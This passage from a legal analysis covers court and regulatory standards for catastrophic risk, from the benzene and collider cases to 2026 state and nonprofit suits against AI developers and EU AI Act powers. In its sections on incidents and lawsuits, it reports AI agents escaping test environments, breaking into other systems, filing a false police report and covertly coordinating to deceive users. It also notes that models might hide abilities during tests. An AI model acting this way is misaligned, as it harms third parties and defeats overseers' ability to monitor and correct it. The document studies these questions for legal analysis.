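Stevens did not set an exact threshold, but he gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a glass of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapour carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well call that risk significant. The agency could make cautious assumptions, provided reputable scientists supported them.

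This is the two-part test from the previous section, and it has the same weakness. An agency that is only 40% sure of a very large risk loses. Stevens's examples also concern the risk to one person at a time, so they give little guidance on a single event that could kill millions.

A plaintiff who wants an order before trial faces another obstacle. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups feared that the US Navy's sonar would injure whales and other marine mammals off southern California. The Navy replied that 40 years of training there had produced no documented injury. The lower courts restricted the exercises under a rule that a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough. The Supreme Court called that rule too lenient. To get a preliminary injunction, plaintiffs must show that irreparable harm is likely without one, that they will probably win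 the case, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Court lifted the disputed restrictions mainly because it thought the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the animals.

If "likely" refers to the catastrophe itself, almost no claim about a catastrophic risk can pass this test, however large the expected loss. A plaintiff might answer that the harm is exposure to an unacceptable risk, and that this exposure is certain if the developer goes ahead. The Court did not address that argument in *Winter*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in dissent that courts had sometimes used a sliding scale, accepting a lower likelihood of harm when the rest of the case was very strong. *Winter* governs federal courts, but state courts can apply their own tests.

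European judges gave regulators more leeway in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The European Union had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. Scientists had not proved that this would happen, and the EU's own committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the drug.

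The Court of First Instance upheld the EU's ban. It held that authorities may act before scientists have fully demonstrated that a risk is real or how large it is, as long as the available data provide adequate evidence of the risk. They may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or insist on zero risk. They may reject the advice of their own expert committee, but only if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. An EU regulator that overruled a scientific panel on an AI model could expect a court to ask for reasons of that quality.

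### The collider suits

The closest precedents for a claimed global catastrophe are the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. CERN, the European nuclear research organisation, built it to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. They claimed that the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet. They also feared a "strangelet", an exotic form of matter that would convert everything it touched, and a particle called a magnetic monopole that would start a runaway reaction. The US government submitted a report in which CERN's safety group found "no basis for any concerns".

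In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled that she had no jurisdiction, without deciding whether the Large Hadron Collider was dangerous. The plaintiffs had relied on a law that requires an environmental review before any "major Federal action". Gillmor found that the collider was not a major federal action because the United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN. She added that Congress had not passed the law to let scientists' disagreements about the collider continue in federal court.

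Wagner appealed and lost on a different ground. In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that he lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. He had to show a "credible threat of harm", and the judges thought he had shown only a speculative fear. Even if the threat had been credible, they wrote, the lack of an environmental review would not have caused the Earth's destruction, and an order against the US government would not have stopped CERN, which was not a party to the case. The ruling is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

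The "credible threat" test came from a dispute over irrigation. Farmers complained that federal managers were releasing reservoir water in a way that could leave their river too salty for their crops. ELR's *Central Delta Water Agency v. United States*, a summary in a legal reporter, says the court let them sue before the crops failed. Salt was already known to damage crops, whereas nobody had ever seen a laboratory make a black hole. Claims about AI fall somewhere between the two, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems but no AI model has caused mass deaths.

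Germany's constitutional court dealt with the danger more directly. A German woman wanted her government, as a member of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy. She feared that the planet might otherwise have less than five years left. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) accepted that a larger potential harm lowers the probability at which the state has to act. For harm on an "apocalyptic" scale, it went further and required current science to rule out such an outcome for practical purposes before a scientific project goes ahead. None of the American decisions requires this much of a government.

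Even so, the court refused to take up her complaint, because she had not coherently explained how the harm could come about. She could not make up for this by demanding that the government disprove her warning, or by expressing a general distrust of physics. Some of the mechanisms she cited had never been published or even worked out in outline. The judges held that the scale of the feared harm did not excuse these gaps, because otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a warning about it. In effect, they required the credible mechanism discussed in the previous section.

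The Bundesverfassungsgericht also distinguished the collider from nuclear power stations. Everyone agrees that a reactor holds lethal radioactivity, and the dispute is over whether engineers can contain it. In the collider case, the government and most physicists denied that there was any hazard to contain. Some AI risks, such as a model that can hack, are closer to the reactor, while others, such as a future model that escapes all human control, are closer to the collider. A plaintiff would have a stronger case starting with a hazard that the developer's own tests have found.

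The German judges left the scientific dispute largely to the government. They asked whether officials had assessed the danger responsibly and considered the serious scientific views. But courts can only do this kind of review when there is an official assessment to examine, and for many frontier models the only full assessment is the developer's.

### Judging science without being able to check it

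Eric Johnson, a law professor, thinks judges can do more than defer. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he argues that the usual analysis for a preliminary injunction "begins to unravel" when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. A judge is supposed to balance the hardships on each side, but no hardship on the other side could match that one. She cannot check the physics herself, and most of the people who can check it belong to the profession that wants the experiment.

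Johnson proposes that judges examine how the scientists reached their conclusion. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is settled, whether the safety work contains mistakes, and whether the people who did it looked hard for danger or were too easily reassured. She can also ask whether their money, careers or loyalties depended on the answer. Judges routinely investigate such questions about people and institutions, and they already ask some of them when deciding whether to hear an expert witness.

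The collider's history shows that Johnson's questions help a judge decide how far to trust a safety report, but not whether the danger is real. Physicists first argued that accelerators could not make black holes at all. When newer theories suggested that they might, physicists replied that any black holes would evaporate immediately. They later added that even stable ones would be harmless, because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying dense stars. A judge might suspect that the physicists were looking for new reasons to keep an old conclusion, but the last argument was also better than the earlier ones because it did not depend on an untested theory of evaporation.

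They may work better for AI, where a developer makes many safety claims and some soon prove false. A judge does not have to understand how a neural network works to see that an agent got past restrictions its developer had relied on. But she needs the internal records that show who knew about the weakness and when.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Johnson's later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), criticises the very small probabilities that experts sometimes give. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who worked on the safety report, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. Johnson objects that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the probability it gives.

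Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this objection as a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. An expert who calculates a risk is really giving P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters to a court is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes 1 in a billion multiplied by 0.999, which is still about 1 in a billion. The case where it is flawed contributes 1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is just over 1 in 10 million, about 100 times the risk in the report.

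Almost all of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's figure had been 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million. Roughly seven billion people were alive when the collider started, so a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of about 700 lives, compared with 7 at the report's actual figure.

Ord and colleagues give some evidence that 1 in 1,000 is not too high an estimate of the flaw rate. One statistical model suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospital studies imply that staff get the dose wrong 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. These figures come from medicine, and physicists may be more careful. But a safety argument can fail in its background theory, its model of the situation, or its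 calculations. If each has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 3 in 1,000.

It is much harder to estimate the risk if the safety argument is flawed, because a flaw in the argument does not make a catastrophe likely. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their example, which gives a total risk of about 1 in a million. My figure of 1 in 10,000 would be no easier to defend in court.

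If an argument for a moderate estimate is flawed, the true risk could be lower or higher. But when the estimate is 1 in a billion, the true risk can be much higher and hardly any lower. The chance that an argument is flawed need not rule out every project, according to Ord and colleagues, because a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 when both are flawed, the possibility of error adds 1 in 10 billion to the risk.

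### What carries over to AI

| | Asbestos and lead | The collider | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm of a similar kind | Yes, at higher doses | None | Smaller incidents |
| Something to compare it with | Exposed workers and poisoned children | Cosmic rays | Earlier models, which were less capable |
| Who holds the evidence | Both sides and the court's experts | Largely published physics | Mostly the developer |
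| What the defence says about the danger | Unproven | Nonexistent | Serious but manageable |
| Who an order would bind | The polluter or the whole industry | Not CERN | The developers in the case |

The formula has a different effect on AI, because developers rarely claim risks as low as 1 in a billion. Suppose a developer estimates the risk from a model at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the developer's argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is then 1.4%, which is higher than the developer's figure but not 100 times higher. For AI, the main difficulty is that nobody knows whether the chance of a flaw is 10% or 60%.

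Independent arguments are also harder to find for AI than for the collider. A developer might argue that a model cannot carry out an attack, that its safeguards would block one, and that staff would notice an attempt. All three arguments could fail together if the model can recognise a test and hide its abilities. The collider's defenders could point to billions of years of natural collisions, which did not depend on anything CERN had done, but there is no comparable record for AI.

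Plaintiffs in an AI case have some advantages that Sancho and Wagner lacked. They can sue the company that develops and runs the model, and a court order would bind it, though not its rivals. They can also cite warnings from the industry's own leaders, which makes it harder to dismiss the fear as one person's invention. These warnings do not replace an explanation of how a particular model could cause the harm, which the German court would still have asked for.

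The Lake Superior case is the most practical example for a judge who is unsure. The trial court appointed its own experts and ordered a study that neither side controlled, and the appeals court then chose an order that reduced the risk without closing the plant. A court could similarly appoint an expert to test an AI model with its safeguards off, and restrict only the uses or training that the evidence calls into question. But it would have to move faster. The Lake Superior litigation took three years to reach the appeals court's decision. The plant was still discharging the same waste by then, whereas an AI developer would have replaced its model several times.

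## What are courts now being asked to decide about frontier AI?

In the autumn of 2026, Florida, eight other states and a group of nonprofits asked state courts to restrict the development of frontier models before any catastrophe happens. They sued under the doctrine of public nuisance and under consumer-protection and unfair-competition laws, which legislators wrote for ordinary business misconduct. None of these sets a threshold for catastrophic risk, whereas the word "endangering" set a risk threshold for asbestos and lead. The plaintiffs therefore have to fit the danger into claims about misleading advertising, unfair practices or harm to public health.

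| | Florida | Eight states | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | Suit in June, motion on 28 September | 14 October | 12 November |
| Defendants | OpenAI and Sam Altman | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies |
| Main claims | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, defective design, public nuisance | Deceptive practices, public nuisance | Unfair competition, based on public nuisance |
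| Limit sought on development | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values | No models more capable than each company's current best |
| Latest known status | Motion pending on 12 November | Pending on 12 November | No ruling or response by 13 November |

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought a separate case against OpenAI on 29 September. One of LASST's lawyers also represents the four nonprofits.

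### Florida's motion

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT conversations with the man accused of shooting two people dead at Florida State University in 2025. He claims that OpenAI concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is responsible for the shooting. In September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, and WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the six orders he wants. Five concern the chatbot, including orders to stop offering it to minors in Florida and to stop misrepresenting it as safe. The other would bar the company from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval.

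To get an order before trial, a private plaintiff in Florida normally has to show a substantial likelihood of winning, irreparable harm, the lack of an adequate remedy such as damages, and a benefit to the public. Uthmeier argues that the state need show only a "clear legal right" to the order. Florida appeals courts have accepted this lighter test in earlier consumer-protection cases because the statute authorises the state to seek injunctions. If the judge applies that test here, Florida will not have to prove that a catastrophe, or any irreparable harm, is likely.

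But Florida would still have to show that OpenAI probably broke the law, and the order would have to address that violation. If OpenAI misled parents by calling ChatGPT safe, a judge could tell it to stop calling ChatGPT safe. Training a new model does not in itself mislead anyone, so to restrict training, Florida would have to persuade the judge that developing models without outside approval is unfair, negligent or a public nuisance. To decide any of those claims, the judge would have to consider how dangerous the models are.

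OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, where the stricter test from *Winter* would have applied. Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court in September. She found that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims even though they relied on a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

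### The eight states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia have each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their attorneys general, who come from both parties, allege that ChatGPT's agreeable design leads it to reinforce delusions, encourage self-harm and help people plan violence, and that OpenAI misled users about these dangers. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. They also want a ban on developing models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

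Most of the evidence has little to do with that last demand. Proof that a chatbot coached a teenager to harm himself would be a strong reason to change the chatbot, but it would be almost no evidence about a model that writes code for its successor. Some of the states try to connect the two. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, describes agents that hacked other companies, coordinated how to deceive their users and developed secret ways of communicating, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. One of the complaints refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A judge who accepted all of Kobach's examples would still need a reason to think self-improvement makes such behaviour more dangerous.

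The proposed ban also puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, which would have to show alignment before proceeding. There is no agreed test for alignment, so the order might in practice be an indefinite prohibition.

### The nonprofits' proposed freeze

According to Nagle in *Just the Docs*, four nonprofits want an immediate injunction that would stop five developers from building or deploying anything more capable than their current most advanced models. The injunction would also stop AI systems from autonomously directing AI research. The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

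The nonprofits' only claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on a violation of another law. They rely on public nuisance, and also invoke California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI and protecting computers from unauthorised access (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The statute applies to a business that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a court can act before the harm occurs. However, judges have traditionally been reluctant to stop a nuisance that has not begun unless the harm is close to certain. The nonprofits respond partly by arguing that the nuisance has begun, since AI agents are already breaking into other people's systems.

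A California judge deciding whether to grant an order before trial weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A very strong showing on one point can compensate for a weaker showing on the other. This approach suits a claim about a small chance of an enormous loss better than the *Winter* test does. But the judge must refuse the order if the plaintiff has no real prospect of winning, however severe the feared harm.

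### Using the companies' own words

The plaintiffs do not have the developers' evaluation data. They rely instead on public statements by the companies and their leaders, known incidents, and securities filings.

Courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true, because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. A party's own statements are an exception because the party cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to question itself. OpenAI, for example, can call Altman to explain what he meant. The exception only allows the judge to consider the statement, and the company may still argue that it was exaggerated, outdated or wrong.

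It also applies to each defendant separately. A warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can be used against Anthropic but does not bind Google. The nonprofits' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman, who is not a defendant in their suit, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, several months before OpenAI existed. It also quotes Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, comparing AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, when SpaceX was not building AI models of this kind. OpenAI and SpaceX could each argue that the speaker was not speaking for the company.

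Florida has a similar problem with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he announced his resignation from Anthropic in September, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". By then he no longer worked for OpenAI, so Uthmeier may need him to testify in person.

Even an admissible warning may be of little help in assessing a particular model. Amodei said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". He was talking about the whole technology, with no time limit, and he did not say how much of the risk came from Anthropic. If he is right and the company's next model accounts for a hundredth of the total risk, the risk from that model is 0.25%, just above the 0.2% threshold in the earlier example about halting a training run. If the model accounts for a thousandth, the risk is 0.025%, well below the threshold.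 Amodei's statement gives a judge no basis for choosing between these figures.

Florida has a more specific warning, about one company and the near future, from Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, he said in September that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. But "meaningful" could mean 1% or 20%, and he did not identify a model.

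Such a statement may be most useful in discovery. Uthmeier could ask the court to let his lawyers question Christiano under oath about the basis for his view, and then request the documents he mentions. A court would require much weaker evidence to allow this than to halt a training run.

Securities filings are more formal. On 10 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated in an amended registration document that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the insurance industry could underwrite. A company can be liable for misleading investors in such a document, so its lawyers check the wording closely. But that liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. The statement addresses only the size of the loss, so it supports a high *L* in the formula but leaves the probability, *p*, open. Its clearest legal use is to show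 that damages would be an inadequate remedy because nobody could pay them.

### What the incidents add

Disclosed incidents are better evidence of how models behave because they do not depend on forecasts. The nonprofits begin with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. They then allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The news reports they cite attribute the New Mexico and Australian incidents to OpenAI's models and the Philadelphia and Georgia incidents to Anthropic's.

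All five incidents therefore involve the same two companies. The plaintiffs need other incidents to support their claims against Google, Meta and SpaceX, or an argument that similar models will fail in similar ways. That argument is plausible, but a judge would want to know how safeguards differ between developers.

The incidents could support a finding that more unauthorised access is likely, which is a harm that existing law recognises. They do not by themselves show that mass deaths are likely. A false police report and an attack that disables hospitals may both begin with an agent exceeding its instructions, but the attack also requires much greater capability and the failure of many more defences. A judge who finds only further unauthorised access likely has grounds to order that agents be contained, but much weaker grounds to halt an industry.

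### Standing and causation

In his June complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General relied on his department's authority to enforce the consumer-protection statute in the public interest. Florida therefore does not have to show that OpenAI injured the state government.

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits must show that they themselves lost money or property as a result of the practice they challenge, a requirement voters added for private plaintiffs in 2004. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms threatened by each company's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

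California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). The association had spent staff time helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court held that an organisation can sue if it spends resources, other than the cost of the lawsuit, responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. Federal courts are stricter. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by choosing to campaign against something.

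The companies can still contest the facts. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risk, so the companies could argue that its spending on AI was part of its normal work and not a diversion. They could also ask for separate proof against each defendant, since money that Public Citizen spent responding to the Hugging Face attack would not obviously be a loss caused by Meta. Timesheets and budgets could settle much of this, and the nonprofits hold those records, which is unusual for evidence in these cases.

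Even with standing, plaintiffs would have to connect the companies' conduct to the feared catastrophe, which is harder for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer would blame the terrorist. OpenAI has already made a similar argument in three damages suits over the Florida State shooting, saying that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

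The plaintiffs probably have a stronger case on rogue agents than on bioweapons, although a bioweapon catastrophe is easier to imagine. Loss of control does not involve an outside criminal, and the nonprofits cite a California law that bars developers from using the defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that its model did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

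### The companies' answers

OpenAI first responded to Florida by saying that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A voluntary pause weakens the case for an emergency order, because there may be nothing for the order to prevent. But the dispute remains, because OpenAI could lift the pause whenever its own staff were satisfied, and Uthmeier wants someone independent to decide.

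Uthmeier also argues that the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction by calling for a slowdown, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. In the motion, he says they have asked the government to "tie them to the mast", as Odysseus asked his sailors. This overstates what Altman asked for, because a company can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still object to being the only one that has to.

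The nonprofits avoid some of this objection by suing five developers at once. The order they seek would avert a larger share of the risk than Florida's, but developers in China and elsewhere could continue. The order would also leave the companies much less exposed to the accusation that they illegally agreed to slow down, because a court would be requiring it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) reports that a group of plaintiffs made that accusation in September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, citing possible harm to paying subscribers.

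The defendants' strongest argument may be that legislators should make this decision. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information but not to get permission to build. California courts will not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid something that another statute clearly permits, and they sometimes decline to use it to settle complex questions of economic policy. The nonprofits can reply that SB 53 requires disclosure but does not permit frontier development at every level of danger.

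Federal policy also favours the companies, though it may not bind the judges. An executive order of December 2025 stated that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The order directed the administration to seek a national standard from Congress. Until Congress passes one, a president's preference does not by itself override a state's consumer-protection law.

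Treating frank warnings as grounds for an injunction also carries a risk, because executives who see their words quoted in a complaint may say less next time, and the public would lose one of its few sources of information about the danger. Under a related rule of evidence, courts generally do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof of fault, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. OpenAI might use this rule to limit what Florida can infer from its pause. The rule would not exclude the reports describing what OpenAI's agents did, and a judge deciding about future training would have good reason to read them.

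### Could a judge write a workable order?

A company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court, so the order has to make clear what it prohibits. The phrase "more capable" is not clear enough. If Google trained a model that was better at mathematics than its current best but worse at hacking, the company could not tell from that phrase whether it was allowed to use the model. Even a single measure can be ambiguous, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

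The proposed freeze would also bar each company from going beyond its own best model, so a developer that was behind could not catch up, even though its next model might be no more dangerous than one a rival already sells. It is unclear whether the ban on development would cover small experiments, or safety research that happens to improve a model's performance.

Under Florida's proposed order, the judge would have to choose the independent third party that reviews models, or decide who chooses it, and say what standard it should apply. A reviewer allowed to approve only models that present no risk would never approve one, but if the judge set no standard, the decision would be handed to a private organisation.

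Geography limits Florida's order further. Tom's Hardware points out that the statute makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A Florida judge might be able to stop OpenAI from offering an unapproved model to Floridians, but this would do little about a model that escapes during training elsewhere. A California court is better placed because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based there, but it would still face objections if it tried to control training in other states.

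A narrower order would avoid many of these difficulties. For example, a judge could forbid a company from training agents in hacking unless a court-appointed expert had first confirmed that the agents could not reach the internet. An expert can check that condition, and it is based on incidents that have already happened. Such an order would disappoint plaintiffs who fear superintelligence, because it would allow models to keep improving. But on the public evidence available in November, it would be much easier to justify than a freeze.

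### The Stop AI trial

A jury in a criminal case has already heard evidence about catastrophic risk from AI. On 22 February 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. They refused to move even though police told them they could continue on a public sidewalk a few feet away, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*. Prosecutors charged one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, with four misdemeanours. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

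Necessity excuses a crime that someone commits to prevent something worse. A person who breaks a car window to rescue a child from the heat could use it. In California, the defendant has to prove that:

- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her actions did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to prevent;
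- she believed that her actions were necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

She has to prove these points only to the civil standard.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Kaufmyn. The jury convicted her on all four counts. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports her, said the jury had rejected her necessity defence, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. His account implies that Judge Michael Begert let the jurors consider that defence, which judges in protest cases often refuse to do. Her lawyer said Begert later dismissed one charge, interfering with a business, on First Amendment grounds. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that he sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days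 in jail, of which she would serve seven. She surrendered in August 2026.

The verdict does not mean that the jurors thought OpenAI's models were safe. Juries do not give reasons, and Kaufmyn had to prove every element of her defence, so the jurors could have believed everything Russell said about the danger and still decided that there was no immediate emergency, or that Kaufmyn could have protested lawfully on the sidewalk. The civil suits make the defence harder for the next protester, because a prosecutor can now cite them as a legal alternative. That argument will be somewhat weaker if judges dismiss the suits without considering the danger.

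## What may regulators demand, and what must they show before they act?

The plaintiffs in these lawsuits do not have the developers' evaluation data, but some regulators can demand it before they accuse a company of wrongdoing. The European Union's AI Act gives officials a range of powers and generally requires stronger grounds for the more intrusive ones. California and New York rely mainly on reports that developers write about themselves. US federal agencies have turned to older laws on consumer protection and exports, and in June 2026 an order from one agency led Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model three days after its launch.

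### The EU's four steps

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The definition covers risks that can spread widely and have "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and security. It does not include a minimum number of deaths. Companies that provide such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

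A panel of independent scientists can start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under Article 90, it may do so if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (RGPD, *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*). Suspicion is a low standard, but the risk has to be concrete, so a general fear of superintelligence would not be enough. An alert also needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, under a 2025 regulation that Springlex (2025) reproduces. A minority could not send one, even if it thought the model was extremely dangerous.

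Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents a company must already keep, and any other information it needs to check whether the company is complying with the Act. The Commission does not have to suspect a violation or a danger first. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

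Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the company's information is insufficient to judge compliance, so missing evidence justifies closer investigation, whereas in a lawsuit it usually hurts the plaintiff. The Office can also test the model when investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code.

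Under Article 93, the Commission may tell a company to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. "Substantiated" means that officials need evidence, but a concern can be serious even if harm is unlikely. In an earlier example, a judge was 40% confident that a model carried a 5% chance of catastrophe. That judgment would fail the test from the American benzene case, but it could count as a serious concern under Article 93 if it rested on test results.

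The article applies this test only to measures that reduce a risk. The next line lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, subject only to the article's general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires less evidence for the most severe measure than for a new safeguard. A company would argue that proportionality, a general principle of EU law, requires at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, and a court would probably agree. The court that upheld the EU's ban on virginiamycin in 2002 would not have accepted a purely hypothetical risk as grounds for the ban.

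The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also gives companies the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules. Officials must state their reasons and normally give a company at least ten working days to respond, although they can act first in an emergency. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure. If the company promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter without proving that the model was dangerous.

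### What the Commission has done since August

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

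It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in EU law, a company may usually decline a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer. The AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, which supports Mondaq's reading. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Nobody has tested in court whether the companies had to answer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that they had replied.

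On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, and which incidents had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The power to demand documents is therefore of little use when a developer has not noticed an incident.

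Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. The Act generally excludes the research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents escaped during tests, and the Commission could argue that a test stops being internal once an agent breaks into another company's systems. It could also argue that an incident involving a model already on sale is relevant to whether the company is managing its risks properly. If the companies are right that the exclusion applies, the Commission would have the least authority over a model during training, when some of the most serious failures have occurred.

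By early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a measure under Article 93. The scientific panel met on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, but there was no public report of a qualified alert. The panel may have sent one privately, since alerts go to the AI Office through a secure system. So far, the only power the Commission is publicly known to have used is the one that requires the least evidence.

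### California's reporting law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have done at least one of the following:

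- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
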